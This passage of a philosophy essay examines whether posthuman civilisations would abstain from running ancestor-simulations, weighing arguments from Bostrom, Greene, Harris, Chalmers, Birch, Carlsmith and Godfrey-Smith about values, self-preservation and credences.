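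Posthuman values would matter much less if almost every civilisation died out before becoming posthuman. If only one in a million survived that long, half of the people like us would still live outside simulations, even if all the surviving civilisations wanted to simulate their ancestors.

### Losing the desire

Bostrom suggests that posthumans might lose the desire to run ancestor-simulations, or find many human desires "silly". They might know so much that they would learn nothing from simulating their ancestors. They might also consider recreation an inefficient way to get pleasure, because they could stimulate the brain's reward centres directly.

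Neither example requires a change in final values. A posthuman who has nothing to learn from a simulation may value knowledge as much as any historian does. One who stimulates her brain instead of watching simulated Romans still wants pleasure and has found a more efficient way to get it. Her final values would change if she had valued knowledge of her ancestors' lives for its own sake and then stopped caring about it. Losing only one of her ten most important values would still be far short of a radical change.

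The harder requirement is that hardly anyone still wants to simulate their ancestors. Bostrom says civilisations would have to converge strongly, with virtually none containing wealthy individuals who wanted to run ancestor-simulations and were free to do so. He thinks many people today would run them if they had the means.

To see how strict this is, suppose each posthuman civilisation has a million members able to run ancestor simulations, and each member independently keeps or loses the desire to do so. For fewer than 1 in 100,000 civilisations to contain even one member who keeps it, each member's chance of keeping it would have to be below about 1 in 100 billion. Members of the same civilisation influence one another, so the real requirement would be less extreme. But even if greater intelligence and knowledge removed the desire from 99.9% of a civilisation's million members, a thousand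 would still have it.

The radical-change hypothesis predicts much less than this. It covers only most people, so a large minority could keep their values, and it doesn't specify which values would change or predict that people would end up wanting the same things. If reflection changes people's values in many different directions, as in Forethought's random walk, some people will probably develop a passion for history that they never had before. Radical change without convergence could therefore make simulations more common.

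### A small fraction and a small credence

"Posthumans probably won't want to simulate us" can mean two very different things. Suppose Maria and Tom both think any given posthuman civilisation has a 1% chance of wanting to simulate us, and accept the other numbers in the example.

Maria thinks civilisations differ, and that about one in a hundred will be interested in simulating their ancestors. The formula then gives 1,000 simulated histories for each real one, so she should be about 99.9% confident that she lives in a simulation.

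Tom thinks that either all posthuman civilisations are interested in simulating their ancestors or none are. He is 99% confident that none are and 1% confident that all are. If none are, nobody lives in a simulation, and if all are, almost everyone does, so he should be only about 1% confident that he lives in one.

Maria is confident that the fraction is small, but even 1% is far too large to justify confidence that we live outside a simulation. Anyone who bases that confidence on posthumans' lack of interest has to believe something like what Tom believes, who is confident that the fraction is zero. To have a credence below 1% that they live in a simulation, they need to be more than 99% sure that almost all civilisations abstain from simulating their ancestors, unless they also expect nearly all civilisations to die out.

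Chalmers, in *Online Appendices for Reality+*, finds a similar confusion in Bostrom's conclusion. Suppose we know that either something prevents large numbers of simulations or most people like us live in one. It doesn't follow that either something prevents them or we should be confident that we live in one, because we may not know which is true. Someone who thinks it equally likely that almost no civilisations run simulations and that many do should be about 50% confident that she lives in a simulation, even if all of them run simulations.

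Chalmers also describes a case that doesn't require convergence among civilisations. We might be the only humanlike beings in the galaxy who live outside a simulation, and we might happen never to create simulated people. Then only one civilisation has to abstain, because of a law, an accident or a lack of interest. Chalmers finds this more plausible at first sight than the idea that many civilisations all die out or choose not to simulate. But even a single civilisation may contain billions of people, and one of them might want to run simulations.

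### Abstaining with the values we have now

Posthumans might abstain because they want to go on living, which is one of the most common human values. Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A civilisation that is about to run ancestor-simulations has strong evidence that civilisations like it do so. It should therefore suspect that it is in one.
2. If people in simulations could run simulations of their own, and the people in those could do the same, the original computer would eventually run out of power.
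3. The simplest solution is to shut down any simulation whose inhabitants try to start one. Programmers already deal with programs that run for ever by terminating them. Changing the simulated people so that they didn't want to build simulations would make the results useless for studying real history.
4. So a civilisation that starts an ancestor-simulation risks ending its own world.
5. It isn't rational to run an experiment unless the chance that it will destroy us is exceedingly small.

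Greene compares the last step with the debate about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. If physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that it would destroy the world, the work would have continued only if the benefits were extreme. Greene says that rejecting this attitude would take "a significant change in basic human values". If he is right, posthumans would abstain *because* their values hadn't changed much, and a radical change might make them more willing to take the risk.

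Greene illustrates the argument with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that would simulate her past life millions of times. The program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it too. Running it is worth 1 to the original Margaret and −1 to a simulated one, and not running it is worth 0. Suppose there are a million simulated Margarets who reason just as the original does. If every Margaret runs the program, one gains and a million die, so the average value is almost −1. Margaret doesn't know which one she is, so she seems to have a strong reason not to run it.

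But her reasoning is unstable. If she decides not to run the program, she can infer that the original Margaret probably made the same decision, so no simulated Margarets exist and she must be the original. Running the program would then be safe and rewarding. Some decision theorists think that deliberation in such cases never settles on an answer. The same problem could affect whole civilisations. If they all believed that nearly all civilisations abstained out of fear, they would have little to fear, and some might go ahead.

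Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, thinks self-preservation would very probably keep posthumans from running such simulations, even if ethics didn't. A civilisation would also have to worry about what its simulated people might do. They might create simulations whose inhabitants did the same, until one simulation overloaded a computer that all the others depended on. Or someone closer to the original computer might see the danger and shut everything down first. A civilisation couldn't rule this out by measuring its own computing power, because if it was in a simulation, it would only be measuring simulated computers.

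One objection is that people already take enormous risks with nuclear weapons and the climate. Harris replies that these are largely collective action problems, in which each country gains by doing what harms everyone. With simulations, each civilisation has its own reason not to run them, whatever others do. A civilisation advanced enough to run them has also survived many earlier dangers, which is some evidence that it takes such risks seriously.

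Fear of death is a better candidate for a universal motive than contempt for history, since beings with almost any goals need to survive to pursue them. But it is doubtful that 99,999 out of 100,000 civilisations would act on it. Some might think they had proved that they weren't in a simulation, or that their simulators had plenty of computing power. Greene considers whether the technology could become cheap enough for individuals to use on their own, and replies that civilisations that survive must have learned to control dangerous technologies. Such control would make abstention more likely, but the argument requires it to be almost perfect.

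Posthumans could also have ethical reasons not to simulate their ancestors, even without a radical change in values. An accurate simulation of the fourteenth century would include the Black Death, and the people in it would really suffer. Someone who already thinks it wrong to cause needless pain could oppose this without acquiring any new final value. Bostrom isn't convinced that posthumans would take this view, because most of us think it good that humanity exists, despite everything it has suffered. Posthumans would also have to enforce a ban, because even if 99% of them agreed that the simulations were wrong, the other 1% might be able to run them at home.

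### Simulating with new values

Even if posthumans lost most human values, they might still run ancestor-simulations. Chalmers (2024) says in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that posthumans would have the same kinds of reasons as people who run simulations today, including science, engineering and prediction. They might simulate universes with different physical laws to learn what kinds of universe are possible. He accepts that ethics, the resources required or lack of interest could outweigh these reasons.

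Knowledge is useful for almost any purpose, so beings with very strange goals could want simulations too. A posthuman might lose all ten of the final values she once ranked highest and care only about building vast patterns of light. If she worried that another civilisation would need the same stars, she might simulate a billion histories like ours, with small differences between them, to predict how such civilisations behave. She would have no interest in her ancestors for their own sake, and if she had stopped caring about suffering, she would have one less reason not to simulate them.

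This kind of research would require many simulations. Greene points out that one simulation of the First World War might be enough for entertainment, but finding out what caused the war would take a great many, each with different starting conditions. A few researchers could therefore create more simulated people than a large audience of history lovers would.

Posthumans who lost interest in their ancestors might still have other reasons to create humanlike minds. As Chalmers observes, people with experiences like ours could live in simulations that don't copy anyone's past. Posthumans who were fascinated by their ancestors, meanwhile, might recreate human history with living people on distant planets instead of simulating it. If they did this often enough, most people like us could live outside simulations.

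An example with invented numbers shows how weakly the two questions are connected. Suppose a woman has a 19% credence in the radical-change hypothesis. She thinks there is a 60% chance that posthumans would almost universally abstain if it is true, and a 27% chance if it is false. Her credence in abstention is 0.19 × 60% + 0.81 × 27%, or about 33%. This would rise to 60% if she became certain that values would change radically, but fall only to 27% if she became certain that they wouldn't, because fear, ethics and cost could still lead posthumans to abstain.

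### How confident philosophers are

In 2003, Bostrom thought it sensible to give each of the three alternatives roughly a third of one's credence. According to Harris, Bostrom later defended a figure of about 20% for living in a simulation. Godfrey-Smith (2024), in *Simulation Scenarios*, quotes Chalmers's figure of "at least 25 percent or so". All these numbers depend on judgements about what posthumans would want, since the formula gives no value for fI, and about whether simulated people could be conscious and whether civilisations survive.

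In episode *#152* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris 2023), Carlsmith says that the argument only limits which beliefs a person can combine, and he doesn't defend a particular number. A person can't give substantial credence to the claim that most people in situations like hers live in simulations but she doesn't. If she now gives this combination 40%, she has to move most of that credence elsewhere. She could decide that she probably lives in a simulation, or that posthumans are less likely to run simulations than she thought. Carlsmith says it is less clear which she should do. He finds the argument forceful, but his gut reaction is still that it is nonsense, and he worries that it may not work if the universe is infinite.

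So the simulation argument is poor evidence about posthuman values. Someone who is sure that we live outside a simulation, and that many civilisations become posthuman, might conclude that posthumans hardly ever run ancestor-simulations. But she would need a good reason to be sure that we live outside one. Even then, she couldn't tell whether posthumans had lost interest in running them, were afraid to or had banned them.

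Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, thinks the argument fails regardless of posthumans' motives. Bostrom relies on scientific evidence about the limits of computers to show that posthumans could run so many simulations. But he also has to assume that we lack good evidence even for having real human hands, or he can't show that we should consider ourselves as likely to be in a simulation as anyone else. It would be odd to trust physics about planet-sized computers while doubting that our own hands are real. If Birch is right, we can believe that posthumans often run ancestor-simulations without having to suspect that we are in one.

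Greene replies that simulated hands are still real hands. If we discovered that the world was made of computer code, we would learn what hands are, and we would still have them. This answers the point about hands better than the point about physics. Birch also argues that posthumans might mislead simulated people about the laws of nature, so those people couldn't know how many simulations a real computer could run. How likely this is also depends on posthumans' motives, and historians who wanted an accurate simulation would have a reason to keep the laws the same.

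Other philosophers have much lower credences. Schwitzgebel, in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, puts his at about 0.1% to 1%. Chalmers suggested that even a sceptic such as Godfrey-Smith should give at least 10% to the claim that conscious humanlike simulations are possible, and 10% to the claim that someone would create many of them. Multiplying these gives a 1% credence that most humanlike beings live in simulations. Godfrey-Smith accepts the first 10% but not the second. He thinks it extremely unlikely, meaning less than 1%, that anyone could and would simulate billions of people in enough detail to include their hot showers, skateboard crashes and lungfuls of smoke. His overall credence should therefore be below 0.1%.

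Godfrey-Smith doubts both that such detailed simulations are feasible and that posthumans would want to run them. The first doubt could justify a very low probability, but it is harder to justify one with the second. If Bostrom is even roughly right about the computing power required, a single civilisation could create billions of simulated people in a fraction of a second. To be more than 99% sure that nobody would bother, Godfrey-Smith would have to know a great deal about what posthumans want.
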